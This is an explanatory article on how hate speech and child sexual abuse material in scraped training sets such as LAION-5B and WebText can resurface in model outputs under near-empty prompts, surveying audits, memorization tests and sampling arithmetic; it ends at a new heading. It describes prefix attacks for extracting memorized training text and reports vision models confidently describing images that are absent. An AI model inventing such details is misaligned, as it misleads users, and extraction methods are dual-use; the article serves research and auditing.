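# How harmful material in scraped training sets resurfaces through degenerate prompts

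## Scraped training data, low-information prompts and what resurfacing means

Generative AI models produce text or images after training on very large amounts of existing text or images, much of which developers take from the public web. A scraped dataset is a training collection that software assembles from public web pages, with little or no human review of individual items. Auditors have found hate speech and child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in such datasets, and a model can reproduce some of its training material in its output.

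The prompt, the request a user types, usually determines most of what the output is about. A degenerate prompt, or low-information prompt, contains almost no information about the desired output, so the training data has more influence on what appears. Android Authority's *ChatGPT and Gemini are 'restoring' blank images into creepy, unsettling nightmare-fuel* (2026) describes disturbing pictures that the two chatbots made in response to one such prompt, a request to restore a photo that was blank or missing.

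### From web pages to training data

A web crawler is a program that fetches a page, stores it and follows its links to others. Many datasets start from the archive of Common Crawl, a US non-profit that has crawled the web since 2008 and publishes a snapshot roughly every month. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) reports that a snapshot holds about 300 tebibytes of data from around 3 billion pages.

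Most of that is computer code, menus and duplicates, and extracting usable text takes several steps. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a typical process. It downloaded the archive files of almost 100 snapshots, dropped pages whose addresses were on a blocklist of adult sites, and extracted the readable text from the remaining pages' HTML code. It then sorted the documents with a language identifier (about 40% passed as English), filtered them further, and removed repeated or nearly repeated items (deduplication). The blocklist checks only addresses, so it misses abusive posts on unlisted sites.

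An image generator needs pictures with descriptions, and writing billions of captions by hand is impractical. LAION, a German non-profit, instead used alt text, the words that a page's code attaches to an image for screen readers or for when the image fails to load. To build LAION-5B, Schuhmann and colleagues searched Common Crawl's metadata for image links with alt text, downloaded the images, and discarded tiny files and captions of fewer than five characters. They then used CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts pictures and text into lists of numbers that can be compared, to score how well each image matched its caption. They kept English pairs that scored at least 0.28 and other pairs that scored at least 0.26. This removed about 90% of some 50 billion images and left 5.85 billion pairs. The published files hold each image's web address, caption and scores, so anyone who trains on the dataset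 has to download the pictures again.

The CLIP score doesn't measure harm, so a violent photograph with an accurate caption may score as well as a photograph of a teapot. Schuhmann and colleagues ran a separate check to filter out illegal images, but they chose to tag pornographic and otherwise offensive material and leave it in. Their detector flagged 3% of the images, and they warned that harmful ones were likely to slip through. Buschek and Thorp, in *Models All The Way Down*, point out that alt text mostly contains what site owners want search engines to find, which often doesn't describe the picture. They also calculated that raising the cutoff by 0.01 would have removed about 937 million image-caption pairs, 16% of the dataset. One person working full-time and looking at each image for a second would need 781 years to check them all.

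### What a model takes from the data

A language model handles text as tokens, short units that are often a word or part of a word. In training, software adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next in the training text. To generate text, the program feeds in the prompt, draws one token from the predicted probabilities, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product:

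P(passage | prompt) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the probability of one token given everything before it. Suppose each token of a 50-token passage has a probability of 90%. The whole passage then comes out about once in 200 attempts. At 99% per token it comes out three times in five. Long exact copies need near certainty at almost every step, and that is why they are such good evidence when they occur.

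*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) describes a model's weights as a store of statistical relationships learned from the training data, which for some works are strong enough that the model can generate the work again. Memorization means storing a particular training item in such a way that the model can reproduce it word for word or nearly pixel for pixel. Whether a model that can do this contains a copy in the legal sense is unsettled. Lemley and Cooper report that a Munich court found that ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics, while an English court held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of the photographs in dispute.

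Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model whose early versions were trained on subsets of LAION-5B. During training, software adds random noise to pictures, and the network learns to estimate that noise with the caption as a guide. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, while the caption steers the result toward pictures with similar captions. Without a caption, the result moves roughly toward whatever pictures were common in training.

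Language models are usually trained in two phases. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published every stage of theirs in *Olmo 3*, which makes it a convenient example. In the first phase, they trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, much of it from crawled sources, then on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and then on long documents. This produced a base model, which simply continues whatever text it receives. The second phase, post-training, turned it into an assistant using example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and rewards for correct solutions. For the larger model, the first phase took about 47 days and the second about nine. The phases overlap in content because the 100-billion-token stage deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning, so a current base model does not simply mirror the web.

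An assistant normally receives each message inside a chat template, a fixed set of markers that separates the user's words from the model's. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, found that with the template, models often answered a nearly contentless prompt with a short question about what the user wanted. Without it, the models wrote freely on subjects from cooking to archaeology, a behaviour that post-training had evidently not erased.

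### Degenerate prompts

A prompt is degenerate if it does little to narrow the range of likely outputs compared with no prompt at all. Its length is a poor guide to this. A single famous name narrows the output a great deal, while a common word repeated a thousand times may hardly narrow it once the model stops repeating the word. Degeneracy is a matter of degree, and it varies across the main kinds of degenerate prompt.

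| Kind of prompt | What the model receives | What the prompt still fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Empty input | No words from the user, though a chat product may add its template and hidden instructions | At most the conversational format |
| Start-of-document token | Only the marker that opens a document in training | That a new document begins |
| One common word | An article, a pronoun or the like | The language and the first word |
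| Punctuation | One or more marks without words | Very little |
| Repeated word | The same word many times over | A pattern of repetition, for as long as it lasts |
| Random characters | A string without meaning | That the input is not ordinary prose |
| Missing attachment | A request about a photo or file that is absent or blank | The task and the type of object, but not its content |

Sampling from an empty input or from the start-of-document token alone is called unconditional generation. It comes closest to a direct sample of what the model learned, at least in a base model.

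A request about a missing attachment is the least empty of these. The sentence may be perfectly clear, but the thing it refers to is missing. Models often fail to point this out. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) collected questions about images in 20 categories, removed the images and put the questions to leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. With extra instructions common in model testing, most models did so in 90% to 100% of cases.

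Degenerate text is output that collapses into repetition, whatever kind of prompt produced it. Kwon and Zou count an output as degenerate when a phrase of at least ten characters occurs at least five times in a row and the repeated stretch makes up at least 5% of the output. In their experiment, which used only near-empty prompts with no topic and no chat template, just 6.8% of outputs met that definition. In principle, a detailed, sensible prompt can also produce degenerate text.

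### Three kinds of resurfacing

Resurfacing is the appearance of training material in a model's outputs. The output can be a verbatim copy, as when a language model continues a passage of *Harry Potter* with the book's own next sentences. It can be a near copy, such as the same passage with a few words changed or the same photograph with slightly different pixels. It can also be a recombination of learned features, where the output as a whole is new but its parts and style come from the data. A harmless example is an armchair in the shape of an apple, which a model puts together from what it learned about armchairs and about apples.

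An image that looks invented, even the armchair, may closely resemble one in the training set. Schuhmann and colleagues illustrate searches of LAION-5B with a query for just such an armchair, and the first result is a picture captioned "Green Apple Chair".

An exact match between a model's output and a training item is necessary to prove a verbatim copy, but it isn't sufficient. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the extreme case of a prompt that supplies a passage and tells the model to repeat it. Capable models do this equally well whether or not the passage was in their training data. Predictable wording is a milder problem, because a model can sometimes produce it without having memorized it. Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, on passages from Wikipedia. They used a prefix attack, which gives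 a model the opening of a training document and checks whether it continues with the original text. When the target was only ten tokens long, the model reproduced about 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of comparable passages from outside the training data, so predictability could account for roughly a quarter of the apparent successes.

They propose a matched comparison. The tester scores suspected training passages and similar passages from outside the training data the same way, sets a threshold that only a chosen small share of the outside passages would pass, and claims memorization only for suspected passages that score above it. An exact match is therefore evidence of a verbatim copy if a model trained without that item would almost never produce it.

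Testing for near copies requires the same comparison, plus a measure of distance and a tolerance fixed beforehand. For text, the distance can be the number of edits between two passages, and the outside passages must then have no match in the training data within that tolerance. Exact matching alone misses real cases. For *The Great Gatsby*, *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) counts 76 sequences that were extractable from the model Llama 2 7B within five edits but not word for word. Of those 76, 31 were extractable word for word from the larger Llama 2 13B, so it is hard to dismiss the smaller model's versions as lucky paraphrase.

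Degenerate prompts make memorization easier to show, because an empty prompt cannot leak the passage. A long, distinctive match that follows one is therefore strong evidence of memorization. The absence of a match is much weaker evidence that the model has not memorized the passage. Cooper and colleagues found that for Llama 3.1 70B and some books, a 50-token passage could support a claim of memorization at a generation probability as low as 10⁻²⁷. No practical amount of sampling would produce such a passage, so a model can hold material that never resurfaces. Matching also requires access to the training data, which developers may not identify. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) note in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* that Stability AI named the LAION datasets behind early versions of Stable Diffusion, but described the data for a 2024 version only as a wide variety.

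Recombination is harder to establish, because there is no single training item to match. The evidence has to be a skew across many outputs that follows a skew in the data or, better, a comparison of two models that differ only in whether their training data contained the material. The existing evidence on missing images is weaker than either. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Pro to diagnose medical images that were not there, 200 times for each of five image types. Diseases were far more common in total than normal findings, and heart attack and melanoma were among the frequent answers. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, offer an explanation. Ordinary training includes no questions with absent images, so nothing corrects the model's answers to them. If the model in effect averages over the images that its training data makes likely for the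 question, it will answer as though the most likely image were present. Images tend to enter datasets because they show something noteworthy, so the most likely image will tend to be an alarming one.

This explanation is plausible and fits the skew. But the derivation assumes the averaging, and Gemini's training images are not public, so nobody outside Google can compare the two distributions. The explanation is also about text answers, and it has not been tested on whether an image generator fills in a missing photo in the same way.

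### The path from crawl to output

Harmful material passes through five stages before it reaches a user who did not ask for it. The crawler has to find it on a public page. The filter, which may be a blocklist, a classifier or hash matching, has to miss it. Hash matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. Training has to leave enough of a trace in the weights, either of the item itself or of features it shares with many others. The prompt has to leave the output open enough for that trace to show, and any check on the output has to let it through.

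The kind of resurfacing affects which stage can stop it. If the filter removes an item and all its near duplicates, the model cannot memorize that item. The model can still produce harmful material by recombination, because the features may come from thousands of other items, some of them harmless on their own. At the output stage, hash matching can recognise a copy of a known file, and some fingerprints tolerate small changes. A newly generated picture has no listed hash to match, so only a check that assesses the content itself could catch it.

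## What audits have found in scraped images and text

Auditing a scraped dataset means checking what the crawler collected and the filters let through. Nobody can look at billions of images, so auditors use software to flag suspicious entries and then have people examine some of them. Each published number is a count of what one tool flagged in one sample. The count can leave out harmful entries the tool missed, include harmless ones it flagged, or both.

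### How an audit works

Keyword search is the method that takes the least work. The auditor counts the captions, web addresses or documents that contain a word from a list, without opening any pictures. The count misses harmful pictures with bland captions and includes harmless text that contains a listed word.

Nearest-neighbour search uses the numbers that CLIP computes for each picture. The auditor starts with a phrase or a known picture and retrieves the entries whose numbers are closest to it. In an interview for *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023), David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online harms, compared the method to a reverse image search that works by theme. It works well for finding more of a given kind of material but cannot estimate how common that material is, because it returns the closest entries regardless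 of how many there are. It also misses material that is unlike any of the auditor's starting points.

A classifier is a model that scores each item on whether it belongs to a category such as hate speech or nudity. Unlike a list, it can detect material that nobody has recorded before, but auditors have to choose the score above which an item counts, and the classifier's errors carry over into the audit's results. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, warn that toxicity detectors overestimate the toxicity of text that merely mentions a minority identity.

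The main tool for detecting CSAM is hash matching. A cryptographic hash identifies one exact file, so it no longer matches if someone re-saves the picture or changes a single pixel. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, stays nearly the same when the picture changes slightly, and the operator decides how similar two hashes must be to count as a match. The lists of known files come from child-protection organisations. The largest in the US is the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which takes reports of suspected abuse material from companies and the public. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, its analysts review a file at least three times before adding its hash to the shared list, and at the end of 2025 it was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies. A match with such a list is strong evidence if the hash is exact. The absence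 of a match means only that the file isn't on the list, and new abuse images never are. Classifiers are the usual way to look for those images, and OpenAI (2026) published documentation for its CSAM image classifier in November.

The last step is outside verification. Researchers generally aren't allowed to search for CSAM or look at it, so they send suspected matches to an authorised organisation. This removes false matches but can't recover anything the earlier steps missed.

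Image audits also become less complete as links die. LAION's datasets contain links to pictures rather than the pictures themselves, and about 30% of the LAION-5B links that Thiel checked in late 2023 were dead. A developer who downloaded the pictures a year earlier may have trained on images that later auditors cannot retrieve. Text corpora usually include the text itself, so this problem affects them less.

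### Pornography and hateful captions in the LAION datasets

In 2021, LAION released LAION-400M, the predecessor of LAION-5B, with about 414 million image-caption pairs and a search page. Users soon complained of pornographic and violent results for harmless queries. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) tested this in *Multimodal datasets* by searching for ordinary words, including adjectives of size, nationalities and names for female relatives. Many of the searches returned pornography, some of it depicting rape.

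The search software might have favoured unsafe images even if the dataset held few of them, and LAION had estimated that less than 1% of the images were unsafe for work. The researchers therefore checked the captions directly. They searched for three words (a term for South Asians, a term for women of Latin American origin and a word for a member of a religious order) and counted how many of the matching entries also had one of seven mostly sexual terms in the caption or web address. The shares were 34.1%, 28.2% and 16.4% respectively. LAION's own safety tag seemed to have missed most of these entries. Of the 11,782 entries that matched both the first word and a sexual term, 9,327 were tagged as unlikely to be unsafe and only 164 as unsafe.

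These percentages call for caution, because some of the entries that the tag rated as probably safe may well have been safe. The seven terms include "hot" and "adult", which are common in innocent captions. If the check also counted strings inside longer words, every web address containing "photo" would have matched, because "photo" contains "hot". Birhane and her co-authors say that the job needs much more sophisticated techniques than string matching.

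These results also conflict less with LAION's estimate than they seem to. The three words together matched about 89,000 entries, or 0.02% of the dataset. A dataset can be under 1% pornographic overall even if a third of the entries matching one particular word are pornographic. When a prompt consists of one word, the relevant figure is the share for that word. The overall share is closer to what an empty prompt would draw on.

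A larger comparison followed two years later. Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, asked whether a bigger dataset is also a dirtier one. They compared LAION-400M with LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B, which has 2.32 billion pairs. From each of the 160 files that make up the two datasets they drew 100,000 captions, which gave 3.2 million captions from the smaller dataset and 12.8 million from the larger. They then ran every caption through pysentimiento, an open-source language tool that scores text for hateful, targeted and aggressive speech. Their measure, the Hate Content Rate, is simply a percentage:

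HCR(t) = 100 × (captions with a score above t) ÷ (captions in the sample)

Counting every caption with at least one of the three scores above 0.5 gave a rate of 0.298% for LAION-400M and 0.344% for LAION-2B-en. Applied to all of LAION-2B-en, the second rate amounts to about 8 million captions.

The paper's headline figure, a rise of nearly 12% in hateful content, is a relative increase. It is deliberately cautious because it compares the top of the confidence interval for the smaller dataset (0.304%) with the bottom of the interval for the larger (0.341%). The two central estimates differ by about 15%, or 0.046 percentage points, which is roughly one more flagged caption in every 2,200.

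The larger dataset had the higher rate in all three categories and at every threshold, and the gap is far too big to be sampling error. It is much less clear whether size caused the difference. There are only two datasets, and LAION built them differently. It lowered the CLIP cutoff from 0.3 to 0.28 for the larger one, which let in pairs whose captions matched their pictures less closely. Birhane and her colleagues mention this, along with the possibility that the bigger crawl reached into worse parts of the web. Either explanation would make the finding a result of LAION's choices in 2022 rather than a general effect of dataset size. Still, the comparison shows that an auditor shouldn't apply the rate from a small dataset to a larger related one.

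One caption in the paper, which reads like a partisan news headline about immigrants and taxes, scored 0.90 for hatefulness, and another, from violent pornography, scored 0.97. Both may be objectionable, but they are very different kinds of material, and the rate counts them together. Birhane and colleagues know of no research on how well the detector, pysentimiento, works on different varieties of English, and they ask others to repeat the work with different detectors.

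For anyone building a filter, the most useful finding is that removing unsafe pictures from LAION-2B-en would leave most of its hateful captions in place. LAION's image classifier gives each picture an "unsafe" score between 0 and 1, and LAION recommended 0.5 as the cutoff. Among pictures at or above the cutoff, 6.25% had captions that pysentimiento rated as probably hateful, compared with 0.24% among those below it. The two kinds of harm therefore tend to occur together, but unsafe pictures are so rare that removing all of them would only lower the overall rate of hateful captions from 0.34% to about 0.24%. The remaining hateful captions, including some about sexual violence against women, accompany inoffensive pictures.

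### Child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B

None of this work was a search for CSAM, and for two years the evidence that LAION's datasets linked to any was anecdotal. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* reports that LAION's leaders discussed the possibility in public chats as early as 2021. In September 2023 someone in the field approached the Stanford Internet Observatory about suspected links. Fortune (2023) reports that the suspicion came from keywords in the image descriptions. Thiel checked those links with PhotoDNA and found no matches, then continued with a better method of choosing what to check.

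Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, combined nearly every technique described above. He began with the entries that LAION's classifier had rated most likely to be unsafe and submitted their links to PhotoDNA, which fetched each picture and compared it with known abuse images. Matches went to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), a charity whose staff are permitted to view such material, and C3P removed the false ones. The next search looked for images similar to the remaining matches, so any false match left in would have led it to unrelated pictures.

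Thiel then started a nearest-neighbour search from the confirmed images. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reports 27 such images in one segment of the dataset. Across the whole dataset, the search produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates for PhotoDNA. A classifier from Thorn, a US child-safety non-profit, estimated whether the pictures PhotoDNA didn't recognise showed abuse, and C3P looked at those with the highest scores. Finally, Thiel compared the cryptographic hashes in LAION's metadata with a list from NCMEC. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reports that the researchers did not view abuse images at any point, and that the links led to mainstream social media as well as popular adult video sites.

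The result was 3,226 suspected items, of which outside parties validated 1,008. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reports that some of the 1,008 images appeared more than once in the dataset and that the researchers called the number a significant undercount.

The audit probably undercounted abuse images. Some links were dead, and abuse images probably disappear from the web faster than other pictures because hotlines work to have them removed. PhotoDNA recognises only known files. The audit also covered just over 32 million entries, about half of one percent of LAION-5B, because PhotoDNA accepted about five queries a second by default, and checking the whole dataset at that speed would take 37 years. Images also stayed unconfirmed when C3P couldn't tell whether a person was under 18.

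The size of the undercount is a matter of judgement. Thiel told Hendrix that dead links alone would make the true figure 30% to 50% higher, which fits the arithmetic, since 1 ÷ 0.7 is about 1.4. His gut feeling was that the true figure was two to five times what he had found. Thiel chose the half percent of LAION-5B he examined because those entries were the most suspicious. The rest would have a far lower rate, so the total can't be estimated by dividing 1,008 by half a percent, which would give some 200,000 such images.

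### The withdrawal and Re-LAION-5B

LAION took down LAION-5B and LAION-400M on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published its findings. LAION (2024) complains that it heard of the findings from a Bloomberg journalist one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. It argues that researchers should warn a dataset's publisher first, as they would with a software vulnerability. Thiel thought LAION could have avoided the problem. It had filtered for illegal images by having a model compare each picture with a set of words, including "underaged", a legal concept that an image model recognises poorly. He said LAION could have removed every known CSAM image while assembling the dataset if it had asked a child-protection organisation for help.

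When LAION cleaned the dataset, it removed tens of millions of other entries along with the illegal links. If it had removed only the illegal links, anyone with an old copy could have compared the two versions and obtained a list of them. People with old copies can now delete everything that is missing from the new version without learning which entries had the illegal links.

To find the links, LAION obtained hashes from C3P, Thiel and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes abuse images online. It compared them with hashes it had computed in early 2023 to stop people from swapping the pictures behind its links, so no one at LAION had to open a suspect link.

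| Source of the hashes | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| IWF | 2.2 million | 18 |
| C3P | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| All three, counting each link once | about 16.2 million | 2,236 |

LAION removed all 2,236 links and released Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion pairs, on 30 August 2024. It also removed 399 links that Human Rights Watch had reported because they might expose private information about children. For the "research" version of the dataset, LAION deleted about 65 million entries that had both an unsafe score above 0.95 and suspicious keywords. For the other version, "research-safe", it lowered the threshold to 0.45, which removed about 176 million entries and, by LAION's estimate, most of the pornography.

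LAION's figure of 2,236 is an upper bound only for live links to files that were already on the lists. LAION matched exact hashes, so it would have missed resized or re-saved copies of listed images, as well as any abuse image that C3P and the IWF had never seen. LAION calls the figure a strict upper bound and says it refutes claims of many thousands of illegal links. This is partly right, because many of the matched links were probably dead by 2024, and LAION checked the whole dataset, while Thiel checked only a sample.

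The table gives a reason for doubt, since the number of matches evidently depends a great deal on whose list is used. The IWF's 2.2 million hashes produced 18 matches, while C3P's list, about six times as long, produced more than 60 times as many. Thiel's list is about as long as his total of 3,226 suspected items, which suggests that it came from the audit of this dataset, yet it produced only 1,714 matches. LAION doesn't explain the rest. If the list did come from the audit, exact matching missed nearly half of the items Thiel had suspected. LAION's count and Thiel's guess of a few thousand therefore don't really conflict, because they describe different quantities. The number of abuse images that LAION-5B linked to in 2022 is unknown.

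### Toxic and hateful web text

Text is easier to audit than images in one respect, because auditors can lawfully read what they find. But they struggle to agree on what to count.

Gehman and colleagues studied two datasets of about 8 million web pages each, both assembled from links that Reddit users had posted. OpenAI built the first, WebText, to train its 2019 language model GPT-2. The second, OpenWebText, is a public imitation. They scored the pages with Perspective, a commercial tool that estimates the probability that a text is toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. They called a page toxic if the probability was at least 50%, and found that 2.1% of OpenWebText (roughly 170,000 pages) and 4.3% of WebText (roughly 340,000) were toxic. As a check, three of the researchers rated 100 pages by hand. Their ratings correlated with the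 tool's at 0.83, which is decent agreement for a subjective judgment.

WebText scored twice as high as OpenWebText, which is surprising because OpenAI had excluded a list of sexually explicit and offensive Reddit communities from WebText, and the makers of OpenWebText had not. Gehman and colleagues suggest that both datasets reflect the natural level of toxicity online, which earlier research had put at 0.1% to 3%. This fits OpenWebText but fits WebText less well, since WebText lies above that range. The paper does not explain the difference between the two.

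They also traced where the pages came from. At least 212,000 pages in OpenWebText, about 3%, had been linked from communities that Reddit later banned or quarantined, which restricts access. WebText has no record of its web addresses, so they searched OpenWebText for its pages and found 2.3 million. At least 63,000 of these had been shared in banned or quarantined communities, including about 4,000 in a white-nationalist one. Of the pages in both datasets that came from news sites with a known reliability rating, at least 12% were from sites of low or mixed reliability. The less reliable the site, the more of its pages tended to be toxic. OpenWebText judged quality by popularity, taking only links whose Reddit posts had earned at least three points from other users, a test that abusive pages pass easily in a community that enjoys abuse.

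Birhane and colleagues cite a 2021 study of Common Crawl by Luccioni and Viviano, which estimated the share of hate speech at 4.02% to 5.24% with one kind of detector. For the same text, the estimate was 17.78% when the study counted every page that contained at least one phrase from a list of hateful expressions. The problem is much worse in some languages than in English. Birhane and colleagues also cite an audit by Caswell and colleagues of CCAligned, a collection of translated web pages in 119 languages drawn from Common Crawl. More than 10% of the content was pornographic for 11 languages, and for one language pair it was 24%. C4 is an English version of Common Crawl that was filtered to make it cleaner, but in their 2023 paper Birhane and colleagues list an audit of it by Dodge and colleagues among those that still found harmful content. They also cite that audit's warning that filters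 can erase the language of marginalised groups.

These percentages can't be used to rank the datasets, because the audits used different tools and thresholds on texts of very different lengths. A web page may run to thousands of words, so it has many more chances than a caption to contain something that a detector will flag. A tenfold difference between web pages and LAION's captions, for instance, would not show that the pages are ten times as hateful. The text figures also date from 2020 and 2021 and describe raw or lightly filtered data, so they give a fair idea of what a crawler collects but little idea of what remains after several newer filters.

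### Company scans and audits since 2025

In 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) audited NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images from social media, image hosts and adult sites that researchers use to train software to detect nudity. C3P reports in *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* that it found nearly 680 images it knows or suspects to be abusive or otherwise harmful material of minors. More than 120 show known or identified victims. C3P didn't look for abuse images that were new to it, so its image count is also a minimum. The dataset had been available for download since June 2019, and C3P found more than 250 academic works that had cited or used it or a classifier trained on it.

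Nearly 680 in 700,000 is about one image in a thousand. For LAION-5B, even LAION's total of 2,236 links is fewer than one in two million. Some of that gap comes from the thoroughness of the search and from C3P's broader category. Most of it must come from the sources, because anyone who collects nude pictures in bulk from websites that don't reliably check ages will collect some of children. The size of a dataset is therefore a poor guide to how much illegal material it holds.

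Amazon has published by far the largest search of training data, and its numbers have been widely misread. In the first half of 2025 NCMEC received 485,000 reports with the "Generative AI" box ticked, of which 380,000 came from Amazon. Pfefferkorn recounts in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that the *New York Times* took the total as evidence of a flood of AI-generated abuse images, and that a US Senate press release repeated the claim. In January 2026 Bloomberg reporters found out what Amazon had been reporting. According to *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), The Star's version of the story, none of it was AI-generated. Amazon had checked data it meant to use for training against hashes of known abuse images and removed the matches before training. For a short time it seemed that Amazon had found hundreds of thousands of photographs of real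 victims.

Amazon has had people review the matches behind the 1,098,047 items it reported in 2025. It now counts 4,376 of them as CSAM and has withdrawn the other 99.6% of the reports. No outside body has published a check of Amazon's review. The company had earlier mentioned an "over-inclusive threshold" with many false positives, which suggests that it used perceptual hashes and accepted very loose matches. The original reports also lacked the images' web addresses, so NCMEC could neither trace the images nor get them taken down. Amazon has since given NCMEC the addresses of the confirmed images.

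Amazon says that it scanned billions of items, so the confirmed rate is at most about two per million. That is somewhat higher than LAION's figure but of a similar order, as one would expect if both drew on the same public web. Raw hash matches are an unreliable count until someone reviews them, and here the raw count was too high by a factor of 250.

Other developers have disclosed much less. The Star reports that Google and OpenAI scan their training data and have found and reported suspected CSAM. Meta also scans but would not comment on whether it had found any, and Anthropic said that it scans and has not reported any from its training data. An NCMEC official told Bloomberg in January that companies other than Amazon had sent only a handful of such reports. Two months later, NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) put the number of reports of CSAM in AI training data for 2025 at more than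 12,000, excluding Amazon's. NCMEC doesn't reconcile the two statements or break the number down by company. One report can cover several files, and given Amazon's experience, it isn't safe to assume that people confirmed them all. Outsiders can't repeat the search because these companies keep their datasets closed.

### From the dataset to the output

Finding an item in a dataset doesn't prove that a given model trained on it. The model could have trained on the item only if the link worked when the developer downloaded the images and the item passed the developer's own filtering. Stability AI told The Register that its Stable Diffusion models used a filtered subset of LAION-5B, but did not make clear whether that subset contained any of the images Thiel had found. It also pointed out that another company, Runway, had released version 1.5, the version the Stanford report focused on. Thiel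 thought the early versions had trained on a broad cross-section of the dataset, including unsafe images.

A model trained on an item may still be unable to reproduce it, since one picture among billions usually has little effect. Repetition makes reproduction more likely. Some of the confirmed abuse images appeared several times in LAION-5B, and nearly 30% of LAION-2B-en, some 700 million pairs, consists of duplicates, according to research that Birhane and colleagues cite. In a passage quoted by 404 Media, the Stanford report states that the amount of CSAM in the dataset doesn't necessarily mean that it greatly changed the model's output beyond what the model could already do by combining sexual activity and children as separate concepts. The report still describes some influence as likely, and raises the concern that repeated images reinforce the likeness of particular victims.

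A model can produce abuse images by combining what it learned from explicit material and from pictures of children, so an audit that finds no CSAM in the training set does not show that the model is safe. Thiel told Hendrix that deleting the known links would not be enough, and that datasets needed a more drastic change, such as leaving out explicit material or pictures of children altogether.

At least one study has tried to trace the difference in hateful content between datasets into the models trained on them. In *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps*, an earlier version of their comparison, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) took models of the same design and size, some trained on LAION-400M and others on LAION-2B-en, and had them match photographs of faces to labels such as "human being" and "criminal". With the larger dataset, the models' tendency to choose "human being" over seven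 offensive labels fell by half. Their tendency to link Black women's faces with "criminal" doubled, and for Black men's faces it rose fivefold. These models match pictures with words and don't generate anything. The two datasets also differ in far more than their share of hateful captions, and a rise of 0.046 percentage points in that share seems very small to have caused a fivefold effect. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the choice of dataset changes what a model associates with a face, but weak evidence that the hateful captions are responsible.

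For studying degenerate prompts, audits are most useful as a baseline. If a base model with an empty prompt produced each kind of material exactly as often as it occurred in the training data, a model trained on WebText would write something toxic about once in 23 attempts. An image model trained on all of LAION-5B would produce something that LAION's classifier flags about once in 33 attempts, and something resembling one of the 1,008 confirmed abuse images about once in 5.8 million. Real models don't sample this faithfully, and post-training moves an assistant's outputs far from its training data. But if a model given an empty prompt produces disturbing material at much higher rates than these, the material's presence in the dataset can't fully explain why.

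## What language models write when the prompt is empty or nearly empty

An audit counts the harmful material in a training set. How a language model responds to an empty prompt affects how often it produces the same kind of material when a user asks for nothing in particular.

### Why an empty prompt samples the whole distribution

A language model gives a probability p(x) to every possible text x. Any text has some context c, which can be its opening words or, more loosely, the kind of document it belongs to. The probability of the text is a weighted average over contexts:

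p(x) = Σ p(c) × p(x | c), summed over all contexts c

A prompt restricts a language model's output to continuations of that prompt. If a user types the first half of a recipe, the model samples from the text likely to follow it. If the model receives only the start-of-document token, it samples an opening according to the probabilities it learned in training and continues from there. A large number of such outputs is therefore a sample from the model's full distribution over documents, p(x).

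The same sum works for harmful text as a class:

P(harmful) = Σ p(c) × P(harmful | c)

Suppose that 1% of openings lead to harmful text 5% of the time, and the other 99% do so 0.05% of the time. The overall rate of harmful text is then about 0.1%, and half of that text comes from the 1% of openings. A prompt with one of those openings raises the risk fiftyfold, while any other opening halves it. An empty prompt carries the average risk, which is far below the highest, but it differs from other prompts in that the user did nothing to bring about the harmful output.

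Real programs rarely sample from p(x) exactly. Many use a temperature below 1, which makes likely tokens likelier. At 0.7, a token with a 10% probability against a single 90% rival comes up only about 4% of the time. Top-p sampling with p at 0.9 draws only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 90%. Both settings should make rare harmful openings rarer, but once an output has started on a memorized passage, they also make it more likely to continue that passage.

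Rare outputs still turn up if people sample often enough. If a share q of outputs is harmful and the draws are independent, the chance of at least one harmful output among n is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each output has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, a sample of 1,000 has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing at least one harmful output. At 0.01%, that chance falls to about 10%, and raising it to 95% takes some 30,000 outputs. A tester who finds nothing harmful in 1,000 outputs can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.3%. At that rate, a million outputs would include about 3,000 harmful ones.

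### Toxic text without a prompt

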